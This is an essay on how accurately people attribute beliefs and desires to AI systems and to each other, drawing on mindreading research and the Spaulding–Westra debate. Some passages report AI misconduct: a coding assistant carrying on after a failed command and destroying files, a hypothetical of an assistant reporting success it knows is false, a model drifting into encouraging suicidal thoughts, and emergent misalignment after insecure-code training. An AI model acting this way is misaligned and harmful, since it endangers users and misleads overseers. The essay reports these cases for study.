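# How accurately people attribute beliefs and desires to AI systems, and how to measure it

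## What it means to attribute a belief or desire, and to get it right

People explain and predict what chatbots do in much the same words they use for other people. For example, someone who asks an AI assistant to clear out a project folder and then finds an old file still there might tell a colleague that the assistant "thinks" it deleted the file and only "wants" to be helpful. The colleague easily understands this and can infer that the assistant probably won't try again until somebody points out the file.

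The remark raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the assistant has beliefs and desires at all, which ones it has if it does, and whether this user has identified them. The answers can differ. Perhaps the assistant does have beliefs but the user is wrong about this one, because the assistant registered the failed deletion and reported success anyway. Or perhaps software of this kind has no beliefs, strictly speaking. The user's sentence is then literally false, but it may still predict the assistant's next step better than a rival sentence would.

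A similar case occurred in July 2025 and is recorded in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1178*. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was using Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant that can run commands on the user's computer. According to a report in the database, he asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. It replied, correctly, that it could not rename a folder it was working inside, and proposed to create a new folder first and then move the files. The command to create the folder failed, but Gemini went on as though the folder existed, and by Gupta's account the moves that followed overwrote all but one of his files. Saying that Gemini *believed* the folder was there accounts for the whole sequence of commands, which is a large part of why people talk this way, but whether the claim is true is harder to determine.

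### The terms

Mindreading means explaining or predicting what an agent does by attributing mental states to it. Psychologists more often call it theory of mind. The philosopher Shannon Spaulding, in *What is Mindreading?*, prefers "mindreading" because "theory of mind" suggests that people reason from a theory about minds, which is disputed.

A belief is a state in which an agent takes something to be the case, and it can be true or false. A desire is a state in which an agent wants something to be the case, and it moves the agent to act. Explaining an action usually requires both. A woman walks to the refrigerator because she wants water and believes there is some inside, and neither the desire nor the belief would explain the walk alone. Knowledge differs from belief because an agent can only know what is true, so Gemini could not have *known* that the folder existed, since there was no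 folder. An intention goes further than a desire because it settles what the agent will do. Spaulding notes that one can want to go for a run without ever intending to.

An attribution is a judgement that an agent has a particular belief, desire or other mental state. To score attributions as right or wrong, we need a criterion, which is an independent standard to compare them with. Accuracy is how closely attributions match that criterion.

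One can score an attribution without first establishing that its target has a mind, provided that something else fixes the right answer. The best-known experiment in the field, the false-belief task, shows how such a criterion works. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner first ran it in 1983. In one version, a child watches a puppet called Sally put a toy in a basket and leave. A second puppet moves the toy to a cupboard. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look. The correct answer is "in the basket", and most children give it from around the age of four. Sally is a puppet and has no beliefs, but the question has a right answer because the experimenters wrote the story and decided what she saw.

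Nobody has written the scene in that way for a chatbot, and an attribution could be judged against what the system does next, what it reports about itself, what its developers trained it to do, or what goes on inside it. These criteria may disagree. The user also claimed that the assistant "wants to be helpful", but someone else might say it wants the user's approval. In most conversations, the two attributions predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ only when the helpful answer is unwelcome, and someone who has never watched the assistant in such a case has no good grounds for preferring either attribution.

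Some people who talk this way don't mean it. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Henry Shevlin (2026) separates ironic attributions, like those we make to characters in a novel, from unironic ones, which the speaker would stand by if pressed. He adds that the distinction isn't sharp and that many users may not know which kind they are making. The distinction matters for scoring because someone speaking ironically makes no claim about the system's mind that could be false, though they can still end up with a wrong expectation about what the system will do.

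### How people do it

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how mindreading works. On one account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* calls theory-theory, people apply general knowledge about how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions are related, much as they apply a rough physics to falling objects. On the simulation account, people use their own minds as a model: they imagine being in the other person's position, see what they would think or want there, and attribute that to the other person. On a third account, people build a model of the particular individual, including character, habits and social group, and infer mental states from it. Spaulding gives the example of meeting a grandmother called Judy and judging her to be nurturing, which implies a good deal about what Judy cares about and will feel. Many researchers combine these accounts. Whatever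 the mechanism, it takes very little to trigger it. In a 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, almost all viewers of a film of moving geometric shapes described the shapes as agents with motives.

### What is on the other side of the conversation

A chatbot runs on a language model. This is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters) that developers train to continue text. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed the network a stretch of them. The network gives a probability to each token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the token that really did come next gets a higher one. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training increases as

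$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the network can use, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. The sum often runs over trillions of tokens. To write something new, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Beliefs and desires appear throughout the text, although the formula has no terms for them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss a short story that a model helped to write in *The Persona Selection Model*. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants the same job, and David writes a lukewarm reference. They argue that to continue a story like that plausibly, a model has to represent what Linda and David each believe and want.

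A network at this stage will continue any text, in anyone's voice. A second stage, post-training, gives it a steady character. Developers lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", let the model write the Assistant's part, and adjust the parameters to favour replies that are helpful, accurate and harmless. Ratings from people and from other models often guide this. Companies also train for personality. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes how leading laboratories do this and mentions curiosity and open-mindedness among the traits they aim for. A product like Gemini CLI also needs a harness, a program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it as more text.

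When a user says "it thinks", the "it" could be the network, the Assistant character, or the whole product. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to ascribe beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, as one would to Linda or David. This is a hypothesis about how such systems work, and they are unsure how complete it is. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports results that fit the hypothesis badly. After further training on stories about human characters, an assistant picked up arbitrary quirks from them, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, and it is hard to see what coherent character would do that.

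The character a model plays can also change during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three openly available models to play 275 different roles and recorded their internal activity as they answered a common set of questions. The main dimension of difference ran from roles such as evaluator and consultant to roles such as bard and ghost, with the ordinary Assistant close to the evaluator end. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near that end, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own workings moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. "It wants to help me" might therefore be a fair description of a system early in a conversation but become dangerous to rely on as the conversation continues.

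Many recent models write a reasoning text, which is step-by-step working that comes before the answer. Developers teach this with worked examples and by rewarding final answers that a program can check. The model produces the reasoning token by token, as it does all its text, and then continues from it to the answer. This text may not be a transcript of the system's thoughts, even where a product displays it, and a model can state a goal there for reasons other than having that goal. Marks and colleagues began a reasoning text for the model Claude Opus 4 with words about taking care not to reveal a secret goal, and let the model continue. The model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a common motive of machines in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had given the model any such goal, and suggest that it filled in what an AI in a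 story would say. Because their opening words strongly prompted the model to name a secret, the example is weak evidence about reasoning texts that nobody has tampered with.

### Two neighbouring topics

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) mentions two kinds of research on AI and theory of mind. In one, researchers study how people attribute intelligence, emotions and even an age to machines, based on how the machines look and behave. In the other, they build and test systems that infer what people believe and want, for instance by giving language models written versions of the Sally story. The accuracy of these systems is a separate matter from how well people understand machines, since a model could answer every question about Sally correctly while its users had no idea what it would do next.

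Attributing beliefs to an AI system is also different from attributing consciousness to it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and published transcripts in which it described feeling happy or sad. His claim was that LaMDA had experiences. "It thinks it deleted the file" claims much less. As Shevlin points out, psychologists routinely speak of unconscious attitudes and motives, and researchers explain insect behaviour without first deciding whether insects feel anything. He calls belief and desire comparatively "shallow" concepts, which people apply based on stable patterns of behaviour, whereas nausea and pain are "deep" concepts that depend on particular bodily mechanisms. Philosophers dispute whether belief is shallow in this sense, but someone can hold that a chatbot has beliefs and feels nothing. Many who study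 the question would be more comfortable attributing beliefs to a chatbot than feelings. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reports that experts widely agree that current chatbots are not conscious or regard the evidence as inconclusive.

Everyday speech mixes feelings and desires. In *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user complains that the assistant deleted a folder named after Claude, Anthropic's rival model, and describes asking Gemini whether it "hates Claude". Hatred combines a feeling with a desire to do harm. We can set the feeling aside and still ask whether anything in the system favoured deleting a competitor's files. Gemini answered that AIs cannot experience rivalry, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a model can learn to give that answer whether or not it is correct.

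### Why mistakes matter in both directions

Attributing too much to an AI system leads people to rely on intentions or abilities it doesn't have. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small vending business in its offices, the model told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. A customer who believed it intended to do so would have waited for a delivery it could not make. Shevlin uses the episode to show how much a system's statements about itself can differ from what it can do. Misplaced reliance is more serious when it concerns someone's health or loneliness. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a warning that seeing a mind in a chatbot might foster overreliance on its advice and emotional support, though it's unclear how far chatbots caused the suicides that have led to lawsuits.

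The opposite mistake is to call the system "just autocomplete" and expect it to do only what a shallow text-matcher would do. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. The model also began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Anyone who pictured a device that copies patterns would have predicted only more insecure code. The wider change did not appear when researchers altered the training requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would write such code unasked, and what sort would write it on request. Even if the model did not literally want to hurt anybody, a developer who refused to ask that question would have had no reason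 to check for the problem.

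## Spaulding's case for pessimism and Westra's defence of heuristics

Philosophers who study mindreading have mostly tried to explain how people succeed at it. Shannon Spaulding thinks that adults regularly misjudge one another's minds, and that a theory of mindreading should explain these mistakes too. She argues this in *Mind Misreading* (2016), *Do You See What I See?* (2017), and a book, *How We Understand Others* (2018). Evan Westra responded to the book in a commentary, *When is mindreading accurate?* (2020). He agrees that the field had taken accuracy for granted, but he defends the heuristics, or quick rules of judgement, that she considers prone to error, and he doubts that anyone knows how often people go wrong. Spaulding wrote a short reply. The exchange is about how people understand other people, but much of it depends on how similar the target is to the person judging, so it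 also bears on targets that aren't people.

### How goals and categories decide the strategy

Spaulding's 2017 paper begins with two friends who disagreed about a video of Eric Garner's encounter with the police. In July 2014, officers in Staten Island stopped Garner, allegedly for selling loose cigarettes. One of them put him in a chokehold, and he died. The video shows the whole encounter. The radio programme *This American Life* later had the friends, one of its producers and a New York police officer, watch it together. The officer thought that Garner was refusing arrest and stalling, and that he was still wilfully disobeying as he lay on the ground. The producer thought that Garner had been trying to reason with the police, and that he was sincere when he said he couldn't breathe. After four hours, the friends had found almost no common ground.

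When two people attribute incompatible intentions to the same man, at least one of them is wrong. Spaulding grants that people who argue about this case often disagree about how police and citizens should behave, and that this disagreement is hard to separate from disagreement about what Garner was thinking. But the two friends had the same evidence and wanted to agree, and existing theories of mindreading gave no reason to expect them to fail to agree.

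Spaulding's explanation covers both what people notice and what they do with it. Any social scene contains far more information than a person can process, so people select what to attend to, largely by category. They can sort a face by age, gender and race within about a tenth of a second of seeing it, and then form impressions of traits such as trustworthiness or aggressiveness within a second or two at most. They also judge whether the other person is "like me". That judgement depends on perceived similarity, which may differ from real similarity, and it changes with the context. Spaulding counts other runners as her own group when the subject is hobbies, and other liberals when it is politics.

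What people do next depends on their goal. If the answer is important, if they will have to defend it, or if the situation is strange, they try to get it right, so they deliberate. For example, a conscientious hiring committee deliberates about whether a candidate will want to stay. Most encounters are more ordinary, and people settle for a quick answer.

The shortcut people take depends on how they categorise the target. If the target seems similar to them, they use egocentric projection, assuming that the target believes or wants what they do. In Spaulding's example, she learns that Sally is a fellow philosopher and assumes without further thought that Sally shares her political opinions. If she then learns that Sally specialises in political philosophy, she might start from her own opinions and adjust, expecting Sally's to be more nuanced. If the target seems different, people use stereotyping,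 inferring the target's mental states from the group they think the target belongs to. This is quick because they can retrieve a ready-made stereotype from long-term memory.

Self-interest distorts the results further. People tend to credit their own successes to talent and blame their failures on circumstances, and they do the same for their own group. A sports fan thinks the home team wins through skill and loses through bad luck and biased referees. People also believe that they see things as they are while those who disagree are biased, and they notice evidence that fits what they already think. In *A Broader Conception of Mindreading*, a blog post about the book's themes, Spaulding adds that people interpret insiders' behaviour charitably but tend not to look for charitable interpretations when outsiders behave the same way. A fan can spend hours analysing a defeat and still blame the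 referee, so careful thought does not by itself prevent these biases.

Spaulding argues that people may attribute a mental state in order to bring it about, rather than to be accurate. For example, someone might tell a hesitant friend "you like trying new things" to get them to sample an unfamiliar cuisine. This can work even if the attribution is false. Westra answers that it works only if the speaker has correctly predicted how the friend will react, so the tactic still depends on accurate mindreading. He seems right about this example, but it doesn't follow that every self-flattering attribution depends on an accurate one in the same way.

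### The conditions for accuracy

Spaulding expects each of these strategies to work under certain conditions, which she sets out in the book and restates in her reply to Westra. The table lists these conditions beside examples of failure from her work.

| Strategy | When people use it | When it is likely to be accurate | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | The answer matters, or the situation is unusual | The person has practice at it, is not under extra mental strain, has no motive that skews the reasoning, and has good data | Someone tired and distracted on a first date goes by superficial cues |
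| Projection | The target seems similar and a quick answer will do | The similarity is real, and the person adjusts for the situation and knows their own mind | A man unaware of his own racism credits a similar man with the egalitarian views he thinks he holds himself |
| Stereotyping | The target seems different and a quick answer will do | The difference is real, the person adjusts for the situation, and the stereotype is appropriate | Someone assumes that a person with a disability must have a poor quality of life |

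A person can also deliberate carefully with the wrong framework. Spaulding has spent much of her life on university campuses and knows how administrators, professors and students tend to behave. If she applied that knowledge to Google's headquarters, which looks a bit like a campus, she would probably misunderstand people's motives there. She thinks this mistake is especially likely when a situation feels very familiar, because people who are confident they understand it stop checking.

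People who fail one of the four conditions on deliberation are more likely to be wrong, but may still be right in most cases. We can therefore use the conditions to predict where errors are likely, but not how many there are. The number of conditions makes pessimism tempting because people may often fail at least one. If, for illustration, each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only 41% of the time, but people could be right more often than that.

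In *Mind Misreading*, Spaulding reports a consensus in the empirical literature that misreading is very common, and cites studies in which people overrate their ability to judge others. Those studies are weaker evidence of frequent misreading than they may appear, because someone who expects to be right 95% of the time and is right 80% of the time is overconfident but usually right. The same paper also calls heuristics reliable when people use them appropriately, so she and Westra were closer from the start than the word "pessimism" suggests. They agree that projection and stereotyping work under some conditions, but disagree about how often those conditions hold.

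### How often projection is right

Westra thinks projection is reliable for the vast majority of everyday beliefs, such as that the Allies won the Second World War, that dark clouds mean rain, or that today is Tuesday. People can attribute these beliefs to the person in the next seat without deliberating and with very little chance of error. People also seek out others who think like them, at philosophy conferences, among friends and in political echo chambers online, which makes projection even more reliable. Westra therefore calls projection ecologically rational, meaning that it is reliable because it fits the environment in which people use it. Projection does occasionally produce the striking errors that psychologists report, but a rule can be good overall and still produce such errors.

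A little arithmetic shows what this defence needs. Take a belief that a person either holds or does not hold, and suppose that a share $p$ of a group holds it. Pick two members at random and let one project onto the other. The projection is right if both hold the belief, which has probability $p \times p$, or if neither does, which has probability $(1-p) \times (1-p)$. So

$$P(\text{right}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

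At $p = 0.9$ this is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. At $p = 0.99$ it is 0.98, which is Westra's kind of case. At $p = 0.6$ it is 0.52, barely better than tossing a coin. Accuracy also differs greatly between members of the group. When $p = 0.9$, those who hold the belief are right about 90% of their targets and those who don't are right about 10%, so a rule that works well for the group can work very badly for people with unusual opinions.

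Now let the target come from a different population, where a share $q$ holds the belief:

$$P(\text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$ this gives $0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26$, so a coin flip would do much better. The expression equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(q - \tfrac{1}{2})$, so projection beats a coin flip only if the majorities in both groups are on the same side. If they are on opposite sides, greater agreement within the projector's own group makes projection less accurate.

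With these numbers, someone who projected onto everyone they met would be right more than half the time as long as fewer than about 57% of those people were outsiders. So whether projection is reliable depends partly on whom a person deals with, and neither philosopher has measurements of that. It also depends on which beliefs one counts. Accuracy will be close to perfect if one counts every tacit assumption, such as that a stranger knows what day it is, but it could be quite poor if one counts only contested opinions. Neither way of counting is obviously correct, which probably explains some of the disagreement about how accurate people are overall.

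### When relying on oneself improves prediction

Psychologists had been arguing about a version of this since the 1970s. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) reported four studies in which people took their own responses to be relatively common and different responses to be rarer and more revealing of character. Ross and colleagues considered this an egocentric bias. According to Krueger and Clement's (1994) summary in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, part of the reasoning was that one's own response is a sample of one, which a sensible judge would ignore when other information is available.

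Robyn Dawes re-examined their data in 1989 and argued that the subjects had been right to think their own choices common, because even a sample of one is evidence. Suppose someone has no idea what share of people enjoy Bergman films, so that every share from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Their best estimate is 1/2. By Bayes's rule, finding one person who enjoys the films raises the estimate to 2/3, even if that person is oneself. Someone who dislikes the films should estimate 1/3 by the same reasoning. Two people who both reason well can therefore differ by 33 percentage points.

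This changes how one should read some well-known examples. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a sample in which 30% of college students believed that technologically advanced aliens exist. Those students thought that about 60% of their peers agreed with them, which was twice the actual figure. But someone with only their own opinion to go on should have guessed even higher, at 67%. The students had more to go on, because they knew other students. The example shows that their estimate was wrong, but not how much of the error came from faulty reasoning.

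Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested whether people would predict others' attitudes better if they projected their own less. Subjects predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their own graduate school, or their spouse. Hoch compared the weight they gave their own attitudes with the weight that would have produced the best predictions, and found that 65% could have improved by relying on their own attitudes *more*. The share who projected too much was 63% when predicting consumers, but only 16% for peers and 24% for spouses. Hoch attributes this to people's trouble identifying other useful information about the target and using it consistently, which often left their own attitudes as the best guide they had.

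These results support Westra's view of projection more directly than anything in his commentary. They also fit Spaulding's view, since projection did worst with the most distant target. But they concern fairly stable attitudes, and two of the three targets were averages, so they may not apply to guessing what a particular stranger is thinking right now.

Krueger and Clement then tried to separate reasonable projection from excess. They had 122 students agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality inventory, and later estimate what percentage of adults would agree with each one. If the students had only been using themselves as evidence, the errors in their estimates should not have leaned towards their own answers, but the average correlation between a student's answers and errors was 0.16. The effect isn't large, but it did not diminish when the experimenters warned students about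 the bias, showed them the true percentage after each estimate, or did both. In a later experiment it persisted even when students learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same response. So people appear to project more than the evidence justifies, at least when judging the general population. Dawes's argument explains why some projection is sensible, but it doesn't show that people project for sensible reasons.

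### Stereotypes that are true

Westra defends stereotyping in the same way. A stereotype is a way of storing information about a group, and whether it is true depends on its content. Most American academics are politically liberal, so someone who uses this to guess an unknown academic's opinion on gun control will usually be right. In the arithmetic above, if 20% of the target's group holds a belief, a perceiver who knows that most of the group doesn't hold it can answer "no" and be right 80% of the time, compared with 26% for projection from the other group.

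Westra cites Lee Jussim, who has argued that many beliefs about demographic groups are surprisingly accurate when researchers compare them with real-world statistics. Westra calls this literature controversial and points to Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian (2017), who draw on research about concepts to question Jussim's conclusion. Jussim's comparison works for a statistical belief, such as an estimate that 70% of a group votes a certain way. But many stereotypes are generics, which don't state a number. For example, people accept the generic "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" as true, although most mosquitoes don't carry it.

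Westra mentions the mosquito example in a footnote and credits Spaulding with taking the distinction into account, but the distinction matters more for his argument than a footnote suggests. Someone who accepts the true generic and infers that the mosquito on their arm has the virus will nearly always be wrong. A comparison between groups can mislead in the same way. If 10% of one group hold an opinion and 5% of another do, the first group is more inclined to it, but someone who attributes it to a member of that group will be wrong nine times out of ten. So even if Jussim is right about the statistics, his findings don't show that attributions to individuals are usually correct. Westra's example of the academics works because the majority in it is large.

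Westra adds that stereotypes are a fairly safe bet only when one has no specific information about the individual. He also notes that relying on a true stereotype can still be morally wrong, because it may perpetuate the injustice that makes it true or treat someone as a mere instance of a kind. The moral objection to the harmful stereotyping in Spaulding's examples therefore holds whatever the error rate turns out to be.

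### What a list of biases can show

Besides projection and stereotyping, Spaulding cites self-serving biases, which are harder to defend as rules that work well in the right environment. Westra objects to inferring from these biases that mindreading is unreliable. Psychologists have catalogued dozens of optical illusions, but these don't show that human vision is unreliable, because illusions make up a small part of what people see. Similarly, people could have many mindreading biases and still be right nearly all the time.

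The comparison shows that a list of errors can't establish an error rate, but it doesn't show that mindreading is mostly accurate. We know that visual illusions are exceptional because people can check their eyesight independently, for example by measuring two lines that looked unequal or reaching for a cup. Westra goes on to argue that existing tests of mindreading provide no comparable check, and he accepts that claims of accuracy and claims of inaccuracy are therefore equally unjustified at present. His own suggestion that heuristics are mostly reliable thus rests only on plausible examples.

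Because of her pessimism, Spaulding advises people to become less confident in their own view when they disagree with someone who seems about as knowledgeable as they are. Her reason is that people tend to overrate themselves and underrate others, especially outsiders. Westra replies that nobody is in a position to give such advice until we know how accurate these judgements are. Spaulding's advice may be easier to defend than he allows, because it depends mainly on the direction of the errors. If people mostly err in their own favour, some correction makes sense even when nobody knows the exact error rate, provided the errors are common enough to be worth correcting.

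### Accuracy and precision

Westra argues that even if shortcuts are already fairly accurate, people have a reason to deliberate, because effort makes their attributions more precise. A precise attribution is a specific one, whether or not it is correct. He compares a forecast that it will rain in July with a forecast that it will rain on the morning of July 3. If it does rain that morning, both are accurate. The first is easy to make but useless for choosing the date of an outdoor wedding. The second would settle the date, but it takes more work and is more likely to be wrong, because rain on the morning of July 3 is also rain in July, while July rain can fall at other times.

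Similarly, attributions become riskier but more useful as they get more specific. If somebody is in tears, "She is upset" is a safe attribution. "She is upset because I forgot to call her mother" is more likely to be wrong, but far more useful to the person who forgot. A vague attribution is enough when dealing with a cashier or a stranger at a bus stop. A therapist or a romantic partner needs a specific one, and so has a reason to put in the effort. Spaulding accepts this in her reply and says that "precision" may be a better word than "accuracy" for what people want when they deliberate.

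She may have conceded too much. Precision and accuracy trade off when a person moves from a vague claim to a specific one, but people also deliberate about a single question whose precision is fixed. In the example with $q = 0.2$, projecting and deliberating both end in "yes, she believes it" or "no, she doesn't". Someone who stops to think, remembers that the target comes from a different group, and changes the answer gains accuracy but not precision. A fair comparison between the strategies has to hold the question constant, because otherwise careful people will score worse for attempting harder questions.

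### Spaulding's answer

Some readers took the book to support a very bleak view. Shepherd, for example, writes in a review also titled *How We Understand Others* that one might be tempted to conclude that attributions rarely track the truth. But in her reply to Westra, Spaulding describes her analysis as "not a global skepticism" and limits her pessimism to interactions outside people's small and typically homogeneous circle of family and friends, where she thinks they are likely to make mistakes. She also agrees with Westra that there is no good direct evidence of how often people err, and sketches some tests that might provide it.

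Spaulding offers a reason to expect this pattern, though she labels it speculation. Mindreading evolved when people lived in small groups of similar and often related individuals, and outsiders usually meant competition or threat. Its function may have been to promote social wellbeing more than accuracy. Thinking well of insiders and crudely of outsiders would have served that function without making people much less accurate about their own group. Many people now deal every day with others of different nationalities, religions and customs, and the old habits may work poorly in these encounters.

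On this reading, Spaulding and Westra describe the same mechanism. Westra says that projection is reliable where it fits its environment, and Spaulding says that it becomes unreliable when the environment changes. They still disagree about how much of ordinary life falls outside the circle. Hoch's results for spouses, peers and consumers are at least suggestive evidence for the central claim that similarity helps. But two strangers from different continents will still agree about dark clouds, even though they differ in many of their opinions, so Spaulding's stronger claim that errors outside the circle are *likely* needs numbers that nobody in the exchange supplies.

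### A target unlike any person

The projection formula still applies to a language model if we let $q$ be the chance that the system holds the belief in question (leaving aside, for now, what would make that true). Westra could argue that $q$ is high for mundane beliefs among people because neighbours see the same sky and live by the same calendar. Some of the same beliefs are safe to project onto a language model, but for a different reason. The model learned from text that people wrote, so a user can reasonably assume that it will treat the Allied victory as a fact. The belief that today is Tuesday is just as mundane, but the model can only guess the day unless the date appears in the text it is working from or a tool supplies it. A user who projects both beliefs will do well with the first and badly with the second, and would have no reason to expect this difference from their experience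 with people.

Stereotypes are no easier to verify. Westra's example of academics was a good one because researchers had checked the stereotype against actual academics. A user's picture of "what AI is like" could come from films or from a chatbot they tried two years ago, and may not fit the system they are using now.

Spaulding's conditions suggest that the problem starts earlier, when people judge how similar the target is to themselves. She says that people project inappropriately when they notice superficial similarities and miss deeper differences. Perhaps the most noticeable thing about a chatbot is that it writes like a person. She also says that people deliberate less in familiar situations, and typing messages to someone is very familiar. Her account was not about language models, however, and experiments would have to test whether people project onto them.

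Deliberating longer would not necessarily help either. It requires a framework that fits, as well as practice and good data, which most users lack. A user who reasons carefully about a chatbot as though it were a junior colleague is like the professor at Google's headquarters. The extra effort will produce a more detailed account of what the system wants, with more details that could be wrong.

This doesn't show that attributions to AI systems are mostly false. Spaulding's argument gives reasons to expect errors but doesn't give their rate, and Westra's objection to inferring an error rate from a list of biases applies to attributions about machines as much as those about people. But Westra's presumption in favour of projection rests on facts about human communities, so it doesn't carry over to language models, which are outside them. For these models, researchers have to measure $q$ separately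 for each kind of belief.

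## How accuracy is measured when people read people

Westra and Spaulding agree that nobody has a direct measure of how often people misread each other. Psychologists have been testing mindreading for more than forty years, but they built most of their tests to answer other questions, such as whether a young child understands what a belief is, or whether some adults read emotions better than others. To estimate an error rate, researchers need targets with real mental states, other people's guesses about those states, and a criterion for judging the guesses that doesn't depend on the guessers. A few methods nearly meet these requirements, and most of the dispute about them concerns the criterion.

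### Three standard tests

In the false-belief task, a child gets credit for saying that Sally will look where she left her toy. Westra argues in *When is mindreading accurate?* that this shows only whether the child has the concept of belief. Psychologists keep such tasks simple so that a child who has the concept won't fail for some other reason. People need the concept to attribute beliefs correctly, but an adult who has it can still be wrong about what a colleague believes.

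Even the right answer depends partly on how people listen to stories. In the original version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) point out in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* that Maxi might reasonably expect to find the chocolate in the green cupboard if he knew his mother preferred to keep food there. Listeners ignore this possibility because the story doesn't mention it. In ordinary life, people have to decide for themselves which possibilities to ignore.

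Reading the Mind in the Eyes is a test for adults in which participants look at photographs showing only the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words best describes that person's state. The score is the number of choices that match the answer key. Westra mainly objects that the test sets a low standard, because seeing that someone looks pensive is much easier than working out what they are pensive about, which is what a friend or a negotiator usually needs to know. The photographs also leave out context, and people can read the same face as happy or unhappy depending on the person's posture. Scores also vary with participants' race, ethnicity and education, which raises doubts about whether the test measures mindreading or familiarity with a particular vocabulary and culture.

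In a recursive mindreading task, participants hear a story and then answer questions about what one character thinks another knows or wants, for example whether Tom thinks that Ann doesn't know that Raj wants to leave. The story states all of this outright, so participants can only go wrong by losing track of it, and scores do correlate with short-term memory. Westra accepts that memory, emotion words and the concept of belief are useful for mindreading, but argues that someone could have all three and still be wrong about people most of the time.

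These tests measure something that matters. Apperly and colleagues cite an analysis of 76 studies that followed children over time, in which the correlation between earlier and later mindreading scores was about 0.40. The scores also predict children's social skills, even after researchers take language ability and self-control into account. But a test can rank people well without showing how often any of them is right. The child who reads her classmates best would rank first whether she was right about them 90% of the time or 30%.

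Tests of mindreading may not even rank adults reliably by ability. Apperly and colleagues describe a review of 273 studies that used 75 different measures, which often did not correlate with one another. Mindreading may be several separate skills, but low correlations would also result if measures were unreliable or so easy that nearly everyone did well, and many of these measures had one of those problems.

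### Comparing guesses with the target's own report

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a method in 1990 that comes closer to what Westra wants. It measures empathic accuracy, their term for how closely a perceiver's guesses about a person's thoughts and feelings match that person's own report of them. The word "empathic" is slightly misleading, since someone could score highly without caring about the other person.

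According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*, researchers typically film two people interacting in a natural setting such as a waiting room. One of them, the target, then watches the video and writes down what they remember thinking or feeling at particular moments. In some studies the target chooses these moments, and in others the video stops at fixed intervals. The perceiver watches the same video and, at the same stops, writes down what they think the target was thinking or feeling. The perceiver can be the other person in the conversation or a stranger who sees only the recording.

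Independent judges then compare each guess with the corresponding report. In the usual scheme, a guess gets 0 points if its content is different, 1 if it is similar but not the same, and 2 if it is essentially the same. Researchers average the judges' ratings and convert the total to a percentage of the maximum:

$$\text{accuracy} = 100 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{2 \times \text{number of guesses}}$$

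With ten guesses the maximum is 20 points, so a perceiver who earns 6 scores 30%. The same score could come from three excellent guesses and seven failures, or from six roughly right guesses and four failures.

Some of those points may also come from luck. If a couple are arguing about money, "I was annoyed" will resemble many of the things either of them reports, whatever the moment. To estimate this effect, a researcher can shuffle the guesses, pairing, for example, the guess for the second stop with the report from the seventh, and have judges rate the mismatched pairs as before. Suppose the shuffled pairs score 2 points out of 20, or 10%. Subtracting this from 30% leaves 20 percentage points that depend on guessing the right thought at the right moment. This correction somewhat underestimates accuracy if the target really was annoyed throughout, because a perceiver who correctly noticed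 this loses credit for it.

People who know each other very well can still get low scores. *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* (Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues, 2016) studied 155 Belgian couples who had been together for about 12 years on average. Each couple discussed a problem in their relationship for 11 minutes in a laboratory furnished as a living room. The partners then separately watched a video of the discussion, which paused every 90 seconds. At each pause, they typed what they had thought and felt during the 10 seconds just shown, then guessed what their partner had thought and felt. Four judges rated each guess. Men scored 20.3% on average for their partner's thoughts and women 19.3%. Scores for feelings were slightly higher, at 21.3% for men and 21.6% for women. Nobody scored above 55% for thoughts, and some scored zero.

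A perceiver who got the general idea every time, but never the exact content, would score 50%. The scale therefore measures precision as well as accuracy, the distinction illustrated by Westra's two rain forecasts, and the results don't show that people misread their partners four times out of five. People may also be unusually bad at reading their partners during an argument. Hinnekens and colleagues cite evidence that people become less accurate when their partner is likely to be thinking something that would threaten the relationship.

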